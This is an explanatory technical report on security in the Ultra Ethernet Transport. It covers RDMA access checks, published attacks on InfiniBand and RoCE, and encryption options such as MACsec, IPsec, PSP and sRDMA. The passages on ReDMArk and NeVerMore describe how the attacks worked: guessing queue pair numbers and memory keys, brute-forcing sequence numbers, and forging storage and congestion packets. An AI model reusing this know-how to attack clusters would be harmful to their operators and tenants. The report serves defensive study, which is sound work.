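# Job-Scoped Secure Domains and Encryption in the Ultra Ethernet Transport

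## Training jobs, remote memory access and the Ultra Ethernet transport

The Ultra Ethernet Transport (UET) is a network protocol that moves data between the machines of an AI or high-performance computing cluster over ordinary Ethernet and IP. It carries remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, first published UET in June 2025. An optional part of the protocol, the Transport Security Sublayer (TSS), encrypts and authenticates packets. Adapters that share a secret for TSS form a secure domain, which an operator can limit to a single computation, or job. Thousands of adapters in a domain can work from one secret, whereas on the web each pair of machines normally agrees on its own key.

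### What a job is and what it sends

A job is a set of processes that belong to one user, run on many machines at once and communicate with each other. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025) calls each process a rank and numbers a job's ranks from 0. The processes often start together and run until the computation is finished, whereas a storage server answers its clients indefinitely. Each job has a JobID, a number unique within the cluster. One machine can host ranks from several jobs.

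Training a large AI model is a job of this kind. Model training now spans hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Silberstein, 2026). No single accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) can hold such a model or process the training data in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many accelerators, and each way of dividing it creates network traffic.

In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different share of the examples. Each copy computes gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights. The copies must combine their gradients before they continue, using an allreduce, an operation that adds up values from all participants and gives each of them the total. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers of the model on different accelerators, which pass activations (the outputs of a layer) forward and error values back. Operator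 parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across accelerators and also needs an allreduce to combine the partial results. Models built from many "experts" add an exchange in which every accelerator sends different data to every other accelerator.

The consortium uses GPT-3 on 2023 hardware as an example. The model's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, too much for one accelerator, so it is split into six pipeline stages of four accelerators, with 16 of the 96 layers in each stage. Each layer produces 50 MiB of data to exchange, and a ring allreduce sends that data twice. Each accelerator therefore makes 32 transfers of 50 MiB, plus one more to the next stage. If the computation takes 160 milliseconds and the whole pass has to finish in 200, 40 milliseconds remain for these transfers. Each accelerator then needs roughly 40 gigabytes per second of network bandwidth,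 and any encryption has to keep up with that rate.

A training job's packets contain weights, gradients and activations, and therefore the model itself and traces of the data used to train it. The consortium says it built encryption into the transport because training and inference often run on hosted networks, where jobs need isolation from each other, and because models have become valuable business assets.

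### How a remote write works

In conventional networking, the receiving machine's operating system takes in each packet and its processor copies the data to the program that wants it. RDMA leaves this work to the adapter. In UET a write goes roughly like this:

1. The receiving process registers a region of its memory with its adapter and obtains a memory key for it. Despite the name, a memory key has nothing to do with cryptography: it is a number of up to 64 bits that identifies the region.
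2. The receiving process passes the memory key and the rest of its address to the process that is going to write. A short ordinary message is enough.
3. The writing process gives its own adapter a request that names the local data, the remote region and the offset within that region.
4. The sending adapter reads the data from local memory, cuts it into packets and puts the full destination into every packet.
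5. The receiving adapter finds the region, checks that the sender's job may use it, and writes the data into place. The processor on the receiving side does nothing.
6. The receiving adapter returns an acknowledgement, and the sending adapter reports to its process that the write is complete.

A remote read works the other way round: the remote adapter fetches data from its machine's memory and sends it back.

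The repetition in step 4 gives each packet a complete address. As *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) explains, such a packet can go straight to its place in memory even if it overtakes the packets before it. Older RDMA networks, such as InfiniBand and RoCE, rely on connections between pairs of communicating processes. InfiniBand is a specialised network technology more than 25 years old. RoCE carries InfiniBand's transport over Ethernet and needs a network that neither loses nor reorders packets. UET has no lasting connections, which helps it to scale but removes the place where most encryption protocols keep their keys.

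In step 5, no software on the receiving machine inspects the packet before the data reaches memory, so the safety of the write depends on whether the adapter can rely on the contents of the packet header.

### The consortium and its specification

Five companies (AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft) began the work that became Ultra Ethernet in early 2022, when data center operators were reaching the limits of InfiniBand and RoCE. Hoefler and colleagues, who wrote the specification, recall that some participants at the first meeting wanted to standardise an existing variant of RoCE. The group chose to design a new transport instead. Arista, Cisco, Eviden and Meta had joined by the time it announced itself as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium in July 2023, and it had more than 100 member companies by the end of 2024. The consortium operates under the Linux Foundation, and anyone can download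 its specification.

*UEC Launches Spec 1.0 Transforming Ethernet for AI and HPC at Scale* (Meanor, 2025) announced the first version of the Ultra Ethernet specification. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) list the three revisions that followed, and *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks* (Kerner, 2026) reported the release of version 1.1.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
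|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11 June 2025 | First publication |
| 1.0.1 | 5 September 2025 | Editorial clarifications, one correction to congestion control |
| 1.0.2 | 21 January 2026 | Further correction to congestion control, editorial clarifications |
| 1.0.3 | 16 July 2026 | Faster signalling (200 Gb/s per lane), corrections to the transport and link layers |
| 1.1 | 12 October 2026 | Short-range links between accelerators, reductions inside switches, programmable congestion control |

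Only one entry in version 1.0.3 concerns the security sublayer, and it clarifies how to form a mask that the cipher needs. Version 1.1 may matter more for security, because a switch that performs an allreduce has to process the data, not just forward it.

### Endpoints and addresses

UET packets travel between fabric endpoints. A fabric endpoint is a logical unit that has exactly one IP address and serves only one operating system instance, such as a virtual machine. Readers can usually think of it as a network adapter, although one physical adapter can provide several endpoints.

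The IP address gets a packet to the right endpoint, but many processes may be running there. For traffic within a job, the full address therefore has three more parts. A 24-bit JobID selects the job. A 12-bit process number, which the consortium calls PIDonFEP, selects one of that job's processes at the endpoint. A 12-bit resource index selects a resource within that process, such as the receive queue of a particular communication library. Remote reads and writes usually add the memory key and an offset.

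Process numbers start from 0 for each job at each endpoint, so a sender can calculate them. If a job runs eight ranks on every machine, with one endpoint per machine, a message for rank 33 goes to machine 4 (counting from 0) and process number 1, because 33 divided by 8 is 4 with a remainder of 1. The sender needs a list of endpoints but not a list of all processes. For a job with 10,000 endpoints and 100 processes at each, a flat list at the source would need a million entries. Under UET's scheme, the source keeps about 10,000 entries and each destination keeps 100.

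The consortium calls this relative addressing. Storage and other services that don't belong to a particular job use absolute addressing, where the process number has a fixed meaning at the endpoint, much like a port number on the internet. The packet still carries the sender's JobID, but the receiver uses it only to decide whether to grant access.

### Four terms from cryptography

The members of a secure domain share a 256-bit symmetric key, a secret number that lets anyone who holds it both encrypt and decrypt data.

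Authenticated encryption hides data and exposes tampering. The sender computes a short tag from the data and the key, and sends it with the encrypted data. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the packet if the tags differ. The tag can also cover fields that must stay readable, such as the addresses that switches need. UET uses the AES-GCM cipher with a 16-byte tag.

A nonce is a value that must never occur twice with the same key. AES-GCM turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bits and combines this stream with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that undoes itself when repeated. If two packets P₁ and P₂ use the same key and nonce, they get the same stream, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out by combining the encrypted packets C₁ and C₂:

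C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If two packets are encrypted with the same key and nonce, an eavesdropper can learn how they differ, which is often enough to work out what they contain. Reuse also helps an attacker forge authentication tags. A single sender can avoid reuse by counting its packets, but this is harder when thousands of adapters share a key, because no two of them may use the same nonce. Hoefler and colleagues describe keeping nonces unique across adapters as a key part of the protocol's design.

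Key derivation, finally, means computing further keys from one secret and some public information:

new key = KDF(secret, label, context)

The label identifies the purpose of the new key, and the context might be the sender's address. The key derivation function (KDF) always gives the same result for the same inputs, so two adapters with the same secret can each compute the new key without exchanging a message. Someone who obtains a derived key cannot calculate the secret from it.

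### One message, down and up

UET has four sublayers: semantics, packet delivery, congestion management and security. The easiest way to see what each one does is to follow a block of gradients from one machine to another.

The training program calls a communication library, which calls libfabric, an open-source programming interface that sits on top of UET. The semantic sublayer translates the call into an operation such as a send, a write or a read. It adds the JobID, process number and resource index, and splits the message into packets. All packets but the last are the same size.

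Next, the packet delivery sublayer gives each packet a sequence number and assigns it to a packet delivery context, a short-lived record that the two endpoints use to track what has arrived. The first packet opens the context, normally without a handshake. However large the job, an endpoint needs these records only for the peers it is currently exchanging data with. Gradients would normally use reliable unordered delivery, the mode for bulk data, in which every packet arrives but in no particular order. Other modes preserve the order or omit some of the guarantees.

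Before a packet leaves, the congestion management sublayer checks how much data is still unacknowledged and holds the packet back if there is too much. It also supplies an entropy value, a number from which switches calculate the packet's route. The sender can spread one message over many routes by changing this number from packet to packet.

The security sublayer processes outgoing packets last. It encrypts the payload and, depending on the configuration, most of the transport headers, then appends the tag. The result is carried in a normal IP packet, usually with a UDP header, and existing Ethernet switches can forward it. A congested switch may mark the packet. If the switch supports trimming, it can also remove the payload from a packet it would otherwise drop and forward the headers, so the receiver can detect that data is missing.

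The destination processes the packet through the sublayers in reverse order. The security sublayer finds the key, checks the tag and decrypts the packet. If the check fails, it discards the packet, and the sender eventually retransmits it, as it would a packet lost in the network. The packet delivery sublayer notes the sequence number, filters out duplicates and returns an acknowledgement. The semantic sublayer resolves the address to a buffer, checks the JobID and writes the gradients into memory. At the source, the acknowledgements release the delivery records. The congestion management sublayer uses them to determine how long the round trip took and whether a switch signalled congestion, then adjusts how much data it allows into the network.

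### An optional layer from endpoint to endpoint

Messages can travel unencrypted, because encryption is optional in all three feature sets that the Ultra Ethernet Consortium defines for products (AI Base, AI Full and HPC). An adapter that cannot encrypt may still comply with the specification, and where the adapters can encrypt, the operator decides whether to turn encryption on.

For deployments from 2026 on, the consortium describes encryption as optional for dedicated training clusters and large scientific machines but required for cloud AI and high-performance computing. It says that today's frontend networks, which connect a data center to the outside world, "encrypt everything". For the backend networks that carry job traffic, it said in 2024 that security would be important in the future for some operators, depending on what they offer.

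When an operator uses UET's encryption, it protects data from the sending endpoint to the receiving one. The switches in between are untrusted and have no key. Inside each machine, UET does not protect data moving between the endpoint and the memory of the processor or accelerator. Hoefler and colleagues point to separate mechanisms for that path, such as TDISP, a security protocol for devices on a computer's internal PCI Express bus.

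## What RDMA without encryption leaves open

In InfiniBand and RoCE, the older RDMA networks, the receiving adapter checks a remote write before it reaches memory by comparing numbers in the packet header with numbers stored on the adapter. The header is unencrypted, so anyone who can read a packet learns these numbers. Researchers at ETH Zurich have also shown that an attacker who can't read any packets can often guess them.

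The two networks share most of these weaknesses because RoCEv2, the current version of RoCE, keeps InfiniBand's transport headers. UET without its security sublayer also sends JobIDs and memory keys unencrypted.

### What the adapter checks

Programs use RDMA through queue pairs. A queue pair is one end of a connection, with a send queue and a receive queue. To connect, two programs exchange their queue pair numbers, starting sequence numbers and any memory keys they will need. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual software libraries make this exchange without encryption. An application can, however, set up its own secure channel.

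From then on, four numbers in the packet headers control access:

| Number | Size | What the adapter compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Partition key | 16 bits | The partitions that the administrator has assigned to this port |
| Queue pair number | 24 bits | The open connections on this adapter |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | The next number due on the connection |
| Memory key (rkey) | 32 bits | The memory regions open to remote access |

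*NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes how the adapter checks an incoming packet. The adapter first verifies the packet's checksums. It then looks for an open connection that matches both the queue pair number and the sender's network address, and compares the sequence number. For a remote read or write, it also checks that the connection may use the region named by the memory key and that the requested address lies inside that region. If everything matches, the adapter accesses the memory. Otherwise, it drops the request without notifying the application.

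None of these steps proves who sent the packet. The checksums catch transmission errors, but the method for computing them is public, so someone who alters a packet can compute new ones. Sequence numbers keep packets in order. The memory key is the closest thing to a password, but the sender has to include it in the request. In *sRDMA* (2020), a proposal for encrypted RDMA, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out that an eavesdropper can easily obtain these keys and modify packets in transit. If the target memory holds program code, altering a packet can let an attacker run code on the remote machine. An eavesdropper on a training job may not need to forge anything, because the packets contain the weights and gradients.

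Programs can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen key. A protection domain ties a group of connections to the memory regions they may use, and a memory window narrows access to a single connection. Few programs use these limits fully. The ETH researchers found that many open-source RDMA systems put everything into one protection domain, and Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 publicly available systems they examined used memory windows.

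### ReDMArk: guessing the numbers

Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, carried out the first broad study of how well these checks hold up. They considered attackers in four positions:

- an ordinary user on another machine, who can run RDMA programs and connect to the same servers as the victim
- an administrator of another machine, who can also fabricate packets with any header
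- someone inside the network, who can read and change packets as they pass
- malicious software on a machine that uses RDMA, which can send data out without the processor at the other end noticing

People other than the operator's employees can have administrator rights. A customer who rents a whole physical server has them from the start, and an attacker who breaks out of a virtual machine may gain them.

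The study covered adapters from Broadcom and from Mellanox, which now belongs to NVIDIA. According to Xing and colleagues' account of the study, the adapters numbered their queue pairs consecutively, so a user whose own connection had the number 500 could infer that lower numbers were also in use. Memory keys were predictable too. Broadcom's adapters added 256 to the previous key to produce the next one. In other cases, the key generator started from a fixed state and served all protection domains, so one client's keys revealed something about another's. The addresses of the exposed memory were also easy to guess, since the operating system's usual address randomisation does not apply to them.

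The attacker then needs only the sequence number. Many open-source programs always started it at the same value. For the others, an attacker could try all 16.8 million possible values in 10 seconds on a Mellanox adapter or 23 seconds on a Broadcom one. TCP uses 32-bit sequence numbers with a random start, which gives 256 times as many values to try.

Taranov and Rothenberger list ten vulnerabilities and six attacks. Two of the attacks reach data. In one, an administrator of another machine impersonates a client and injects packets into its connection. In the other, a client guesses a memory key to access memory that the server opened to another client, which works when both clients are in the same protection domain.

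Three more attacks deny service. In the first, an attacker injects an invalid packet into a connection, which puts the queue pair into an error state and ends the connection. In the second, a client opens connections until the adapter has none left. The 24-bit numbering would allow millions, but the Broadcom adapters stopped at 32,707 and the Mellanox adapters at 261,359. In the third, a client sends too many requests, and one or two attacking machines cut other clients' read throughput by a factor of eight to ten. The sixth attack uses RDMA for another purpose, such as moving stolen data undetected.

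Victims have little chance of noticing. Remote reads and writes bypass the server's processor, so its logs do not mention them.

Much of this comes from poorly chosen queue pair numbers and memory keys, which vendors could instead draw at random. Doing so would hinder the two attackers on other machines but not the third, who reads the numbers from passing packets.

### NeVerMore: forging storage traffic

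A year later, Taranov and colleagues, mostly the same group, studied NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol that often runs over RDMA and lets one machine use a solid-state drive in another as if it were its own. They tested the two most popular implementations, one in the Linux kernel and one in SPDK, an open-source storage toolkit that runs outside the kernel.

The researchers assumed two kinds of attacker, neither of whom could eavesdrop. One was an administrator of another machine, as in the earlier study. The other, which was new, was an unprivileged user on a machine at one end of the victim's connection. This user shares a physical adapter with the victim without virtualisation to separate them, which the researchers describe as the common situation in private clusters.

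The second attacker was more troubling. An InfiniBand or RoCE packet identifies its destination queue pair but not its source. The designers left out the source because a connection has only two ends, so they assumed the receiver could infer it. But none of the tested adapters stopped a second program from setting up an endpoint aimed at the same destination, and packets from that endpoint look exactly like the victim's. The operating system normally prevents one user from writing into another's connection, but it could not prevent this, even when the connection belonged to the kernel.

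The attacker still had to find the right queue pair number and packet sequence number. The researchers examined 31 adapters of five models, three from Mellanox and two from Broadcom. All assigned queue pair numbers in sequence, starting after every restart from a fixed value no higher than 1,536. Storage connections usually open when a machine starts, so their queue pair numbers are among the first assigned. Trying every packet sequence number took 1.6 seconds on a recent Mellanox adapter.

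With this method an unprivileged user could overwrite any block on the remote drive, regardless of the operating system's file permissions. The attacker could also send the client false data in response to a read, without changing the data on the drive. In both cases the genuine packet arrives later with the same sequence number, so the adapter discards it as a duplicate.

The researchers tested seven attacks on the storage protocol. The table shows which ones worked for each attacker, with and without IPsec (an internet standard for encrypting IP packets) on the link between the two machines.

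| Attack | Local user, with or without IPsec | Remote administrator, no IPsec | Remote administrator, with IPsec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a storage request | yes | yes | no |
| Forge a storage response | yes | yes | no |
| Overwrite memory | yes | yes | no |
| Use up all connections | yes | no | no |
| Forge a congestion signal | no | yes | no |
| Forge a disconnect request | yes | yes | yes |
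| Break the connection with an invalid packet | yes | yes | no |

IPsec stopped nearly every attack available to a remote administrator but none available to the local user. It applies to all traffic between two IP addresses, and the local attacker shared the victim's address. Any encryption that gives one key to everyone behind an adapter has this limit. The storage protocol's login procedure, which checks the identity of client and server when they connect, made no difference to any of the seven attacks because later packets carry no proof of identity.

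An attacker can forge congestion signals knowing only the right queue pair number. Normally, switches mark packets when a link fills up, and the receiver then signals the sender to slow down. In the test, a stream of forged signals reduced a connection from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. A training job waits for its slowest participant at every allreduce, so a single throttled connection could hold up all the others.

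The forged disconnect worked even with IPsec because it exploited a weakness in the connection manager, the software that opens and closes connections. The manager accepted messages from any sender who knew two 32-bit secrets. It derived the secrets from one random value and a counter, so they differed very little, and the researchers recovered a pair within an hour. The forged message then caused the storage software to close the connection.

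A cluster's exposure depends partly on its software, since not every result held for both implementations. SPDK uses one memory key for all its buffers and places them at a known address, which made its memory easy to overwrite. The Linux kernel opens memory to remote access only during a request, and the researchers considered it mostly resilient to that attack.

The exposure also depends on how the operator divides up machines. In a cloud that gives each customer whole servers, customers don't share an adapter with unprivileged strangers, but every customer has the powers of the remote administrator. On a shared university cluster, users often do share an adapter with strangers but don't have administrator powers.

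### What vendors have changed

The researchers reported their findings to Mellanox, Broadcom and Intel before publication. At least one later change addresses a weakness similar to those they described. InfiniBand protects connectionless messages, such as those of the connection manager, with another number, the queue key. The standard reserves half of the possible keys for privileged software, including the one the connection manager uses, but Linux used to let ordinary users choose them too.

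In June 2023 Edward Srouji of NVIDIA submitted a Linux kernel patch that blocks this. Gunthorpe (2023) quotes it in *RDMA/uverbs*, a reply on the developers' mailing list. The patch should prevent unprivileged users from forging disconnect requests, although the stated reason for it is compliance with the InfiniBand standard, not the attack. Administrators can still choose any value.

The restriction broke assumptions in existing applications. According to its *Networking ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes*, NVIDIA made the restriction the default in one release, then turned it off in the next to give customers time to update their software, and announced that a later release would turn it back on. The mainline kernel enables the restriction by default, but Haddad (2023) added a setting that lets administrators lift it. An operator who relies on the restriction therefore has to check how each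 machine is configured.

Administrators can also cap the number of connections and memory regions that a group of processes may create. Linux already had this feature when the storage study appeared, but Taranov and colleagues found that few administrators knew of it. Resource exhaustion is still a problem on newer hardware. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) demonstrated attacks in which one container, an isolated package of software on a shared machine, uses up the RDMA adapter's caches and processing units and slows its neighbours. *MTRDMA* (2026) measured a 94.5% performance loss for the victim of such an attack. Software-enforced quotas on new connections and memory regions reduced the loss to 0.08%. Encryption does not prevent these attacks, because the attacker's requests are valid.

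The packet format has stayed the same. Taranov and colleagues proposed a four-byte header for the source queue pair number, which would let a receiver tell two local users apart, but adding it would require changing the InfiniBand standard. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) still describes RDMA as lacking built-in encryption or authentication, so operators who want either have to add it from outside.

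### Partitions, VLANs and overlays

Most operators keep their tenants apart by other means: they label the traffic and let the network equipment enforce the labels.

InfiniBand labels packets with a partition key. A central program, the subnet manager, gives every port a list of the partitions it belongs to, and the adapter discards packets that carry a key from any other partition. Switches can make the same check. One bit of the key distinguishes full members from limited ones, and two limited members cannot communicate with each other. This lets many clients use the same storage server without being able to reach one another.

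RoCE packets have a field for the partition key too, but Ethernet has no subnet manager to fill in the lists, and the field normally holds a default value. Operators use virtual LANs (VLANs) instead. A tag in the Ethernet header identifies the VLAN by a 12-bit number, and a switch forwards the packet only to ports that belong to that VLAN. Twelve bits allow about 4,000 networks, which is too few for a large cloud. Overlays such as VXLAN wrap the tenant's entire Ethernet frame in another UDP packet with a 24-bit network number. The adapter, the host software or the nearest switch adds this wrapping at one end and removes it at the other.

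The labels are no more secret than memory keys. They work because a tenant cannot choose them, or cannot get a packet with the wrong label past the first switch. If the labels are enforced, packets from the remote attackers in the ETH studies never reach the victim's adapter, so the attacks fail before any guessing begins.

Isolation then depends on the configuration. If an administrator assigns a port to the wrong VLAN, the tenants on both sides are exposed to each other, and no later check catches the mistake. If the tenant's own machine applies the label, a tenant with administrator rights may be able to change it. InfiniBand users generally believed that only the subnet manager could assign a port's address, but researchers in the storage study found that an administrator could change the address of a local port. The subnet manager took several seconds to correct the address, and in that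 time the researchers were able to inject packets.

Labels also don't protect tenants in the same group from each other. Tenants who use the same storage service can reach the same adapter, so all the weaknesses described above still apply. Xing and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with programmable switches that check that each packet came from where its claimed sender is attached. Their system authenticates senders without slowing the servers. According to Taranov and colleagues, it cannot recognise forged congestion signals. It also depends on the network being trustworthy, as a VLAN does.

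None of this prevents eavesdropping. Switches use a VLAN tag to decide where to send a packet, but the contents remain readable to anyone with a tap on the cable, control of a switch or access to a port that copies traffic for diagnosis.

### When labels are enough

For many clusters this is still a sensible arrangement. The partition key is already part of every InfiniBand packet, so using it adds no bandwidth overhead. A VLAN tag takes up four bytes. VXLAN adds about 50 bytes, or a little over 1% on a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. Adapters don't need encryption hardware, and nobody has to distribute encryption keys or replace them when a machine fails. Network teams know these tools well and already use them for everything else.

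The attacks also require an attacker who can send packets to the victim or observe packets in transit. There may be no such attacker in a laboratory's own training cluster, where a single team controls the machines and the switches are in a locked hall. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) calls RDMA's memory keys suitable for trusted high-performance clusters but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key or an overly broad memory region can expose one tenant's data to another. Even for clouds, some designers prefer improving access control to encrypting traffic. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) takes this approach for containers on Slingshot, HPE's high-performance network, and contrasts it with encryption.

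The argument's weak point is its assumption that the network can be trusted. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that shared data center infrastructure is often misconfigured or late in receiving security updates, and that malicious insiders can place themselves between two machines. It cites a 2013 incident that led operators to encrypt more of their internal traffic. Google and Meta now encrypt traffic inside their data centers with TLS, the protocol that protects websites.

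An operator who trusts everyone with access to the switches and cables can reasonably keep using labels and focus on configuring them correctly. A customer who rents machines in someone else's data center usually can't inspect that configuration and has to trust the operator to get it right.

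## Adding encryption to RDMA with MACsec, IPsec or PSP

An operator who doesn't trust the network has to encrypt the traffic, but doing so in the program that produces the data has two problems, according to *sRDMA* (Taranov, 2021), a talk about an encrypted version of RDMA. The receiving processor has to decrypt the data, which is the kind of work RDMA was supposed to remove. The program also can't defend against an attacker who records a packet and sends it again, because the network adapter acts on the packet before any software sees it.

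TLS doesn't fit either. Gao and colleagues point out that it rejects data that arrives out of order, and UET delivers bulk data in no particular order.

*RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for RDMA on programmable adapters, argues for adding encryption in the network hardware so that data can still bypass the processor and the operating system. MACsec, IPsec and PSP can all run in hardware, but they protect different parts of a packet's path.

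### MACsec: one link at a time

MACsec is a standard for encrypting Ethernet links. The two devices at the ends of a cable, such as an adapter and a switch port, share a key. The sending device encrypts everything after the Ethernet addresses, including the IP header, and the receiving device decrypts it. If the receiving device is a switch, it then reads the destination, picks an outgoing port and encrypts the packet again under the key for the next link. On a path through three switches, a packet crosses four encrypted links and is readable inside each switch.

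Every device on the path therefore has to be trustworthy, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* notes. MACsec stops an eavesdropper with a tap on the cable, but not one who controls a switch or has access to a port that copies traffic for diagnosis. It also does not help a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator runs the switches that hold the keys.

MACsec also does little against forged RDMA packets. In the ReDMArk attacks, the attacker sends them from an ordinary machine on the same network. That machine has its own MACsec link, so the first switch accepts the forged packet, and each later link encrypts it like any other.

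MACsec's advantage is that the number of keys doesn't depend on the job. An adapter with one cable has one MACsec partner, whether the job has ten endpoints or 10,000. The drawback is that every port along the path needs a hardware encryption engine that keeps up with the full speed of the link.

### IPsec: one pair of hosts at a time

IPsec encrypts packets sent from one IP address to another. The two hosts first agree on keys, usually through the IKEv2 handshake protocol. For each direction of traffic, each host then stores a record called a security association, which contains a key, a packet counter and the chosen cipher. The receiver uses a number in each packet to find the right record. Switches can read the IP addresses but not the RDMA headers or the data. If the adapters do the encryption, the traffic is unencrypted only inside the two hosts.

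IPsec stops eavesdroppers in the network and anyone on a third machine who forges packets. As the storage attacks showed, it doesn't stop a local user who shares the victim's IP address. Taranov attributes this to a mismatch between the protocols, since the operating system sets IPsec policy for each remote address and IPsec doesn't distinguish between the queue pairs behind that address.

Hardware for IPsec over RoCE has existed since at least 2020, when Mellanox offered it in its ConnectX-6 Dx adapter. Native InfiniBand traffic can't use it. Diamond (2022), a US Air Force thesis on securing InfiniBand, explains that many tools for encrypting IP packets run in the operating system's kernel, which RDMA bypasses to gain speed.

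Diamond used NVIDIA's BlueField-2, a 100-gigabit adapter that can process traffic without routine help from its own processor cores. The adapter's accelerators can encrypt nearly 86 gigabits per second of RoCE traffic with IPsec. That is a good result for a 100-gigabit card, but each accelerator in the GPT-3 example needed 320 gigabits per second (40 gigabytes).

IPsec also encrypts the UDP header, so switches can't read the port number they use to spread RoCE traffic over several routes. A draft standard from the IETF (2026), the body that standardises internet protocols, lists several attempts to add a readable flow identifier to IPsec so that switches can spread the traffic again.

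The other problem is scale. *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source* (Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, 2022) explains why Google rejected IPsec for traffic inside its data centers. Google wanted a separate key for every connection, but IPsec engines were built for a small number of tunnels between sites. Storing 256 bytes of encryption state for each direction of 10 million connections would take 5 gigabytes of memory on the adapter. The tables holding this state are also slow to update, and Google's adapters had to handle 100,000 new connections per second at peak.

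### PSP: receive keys from one secret

Google designed PSP to get rid of the receiver's table. (The name is a recursive acronym for PSP Security Protocol.) The receiving adapter keeps a single secret, which Google calls the master key and Linux calls the device key, and computes every other receive key from it:

receive key = KDF(device key, index in the packet header)

Setting up a connection works roughly like this:

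1. The receiving adapter picks an index for the connection and derives a key from the index and its device key.
2. The receiving host sends the index and the derived key to the sender over a channel that is already secure. PSP doesn't prescribe one, but TLS would do.
3. The sending host stores the derived key. For each packet, it hands the key to its own adapter along with the instruction to send.
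4. The sending adapter encrypts the packet and writes the index into the header.
5. The receiving adapter reads the index, derives the same key again, checks the tag and decrypts the packet.

The two hosts do this separately for each direction. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, a receiver needs the same amount of memory however many connections it has. Senders still have to store their keys, but they can use slower memory because a delay in fetching a key only holds a packet back. The same delay at a receiver can cause it to drop arriving packets.

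The sender can choose how much of the packet to leave readable. Google leaves part of the TCP header readable so that it can sample traffic in the network and identify which application sent it. The tag still covers the readable part, so nobody can alter it unnoticed.

Software encryption had used about 0.7% of Google's entire processing power, and Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh report that moving it to the adapters saved 0.5%. PSP, combined with a technique that avoids copying data, tripled throughput for one-megabyte remote calls. These results show that the design works at scale, but they come from general data center traffic over TCP, so they are limited evidence of how it would perform in a training job.

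An operator who wants PSP for RDMA today faces several obstacles. The Linux version supports only TCP connections, requires a PSP-capable adapter at both ends and has no software fallback. Google wrote a software version to communicate with its older machines. Hosts also have no standard way to agree to use PSP.

The adapter usually replaces its device key once a day and keeps the previous one, and a bit in each packet indicates which of the two to use. Applications are supposed to reconnect before the next replacement, so a training run that lasts for weeks would have to renew its connections every day or so.

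Gao and colleagues consider both PSP and IPsec incompatible with confidential computing, in which a program runs in a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't inspect. With either protocol, the program's data has to leave that protected part before it is encrypted.

### sRDMA: authentication in the adapter

The options so far treat RDMA as ordinary network traffic, but *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) builds encryption into RDMA itself. An application installs a key on a queue pair and chooses whether the adapter authenticates only the headers, authenticates the whole packet, or authenticates the packet and encrypts its data. Because each connection has its own key, the receiver can now distinguish two users on the same machine, provided they can't obtain each other's keys.

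RDMA packets already carry a sequence number that would make a convenient nonce, but it has only 24 bits. An adapter that sends 200 million packets per second would start to repeat nonces after about 80 milliseconds. In sRDMA, both adapters therefore keep a 64-bit counter and transmit only the lowest 24 bits. Packets on these connections arrive in order, so the receiver can work out the rest. UET can't rely on this method alone, because its packets may arrive in any order and thousands of senders may share a key.

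To save memory, an application can install one key for a whole protection domain, the group of connections and memory regions that belong together. Both adapters then derive the key for each connection from this shared key, their addresses and the queue pair numbers. Taranov and colleagues compare the overhead for N connections with 128-bit keys:

| | Key storage | Counter storage | Extra header per packet |
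|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 16 bytes × N | 16 bytes × N | 32 bytes |
| sRDMA, one key per connection | 16 bytes × N | 10 bytes × N | 16 bytes |
| sRDMA, one key per protection domain | 16 bytes | 10 bytes × N | 16 bytes |

For a packet with 4,096 bytes of data, the difference in headers is less than half a percent. It matters more for small messages.

The team built a prototype on a Broadcom Stingray, an adapter with eight ARM processor cores and hardware support for cryptography. For a write, the host passes the data to its adapter, which protects the packet and sends it. The adapter at the other end checks the packet, then writes the data into its host's memory. The prototype ran at line rate (the full speed of the link) and increased latency by less than 9%.

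sRDMA shows that authenticated RDMA need not be slow, but the result comes from one model of adapter with general-purpose cores, not from a large cluster. It also requires new packet headers, which existing adapters don't understand. Its protection domain key is close in spirit to the domain key in Ultra Ethernet, and Torsten Hoefler helped to write both designs.

### Encrypting in the switch

If the adapters can't encrypt, a switch might encrypt the traffic instead. In May 2026, Bångsbo and colleagues connected two servers with 40-gigabit RDMA adapters through an Intel Tofino programmable switch, which encrypted the payload of RDMA packets with AES-128.

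The Tofino switch has no encryption hardware, so the researchers replaced the cipher's arithmetic with lookups in large tables. AES-128 processes data in 16-byte blocks, each of which takes ten rounds. The switch can do one round each time a packet passes through it, so each block takes ten passes. A 128-byte payload takes 80 passes, and a typical RDMA payload of 4,096 bytes would take 2,560.

| Payload | Highest rate with negligible loss |
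|---|---|
| 16 bytes | 0.37 Gb/s |
| 32 bytes | 0.76 Gb/s |
| 64 bytes | 1.83 Gb/s |
| 128 bytes | 1.90 Gb/s |
| 256 bytes | None: 18% loss at only 0.03 Gb/s |
| 384 bytes | The program would not compile |

Without encryption, RDMA writes between the same servers reached 37.2 gigabits per second. For 128-byte payloads, encryption on the switch reached 169 megabits per second, compared with 45 on the server's processor, but the processor was running a Python script.

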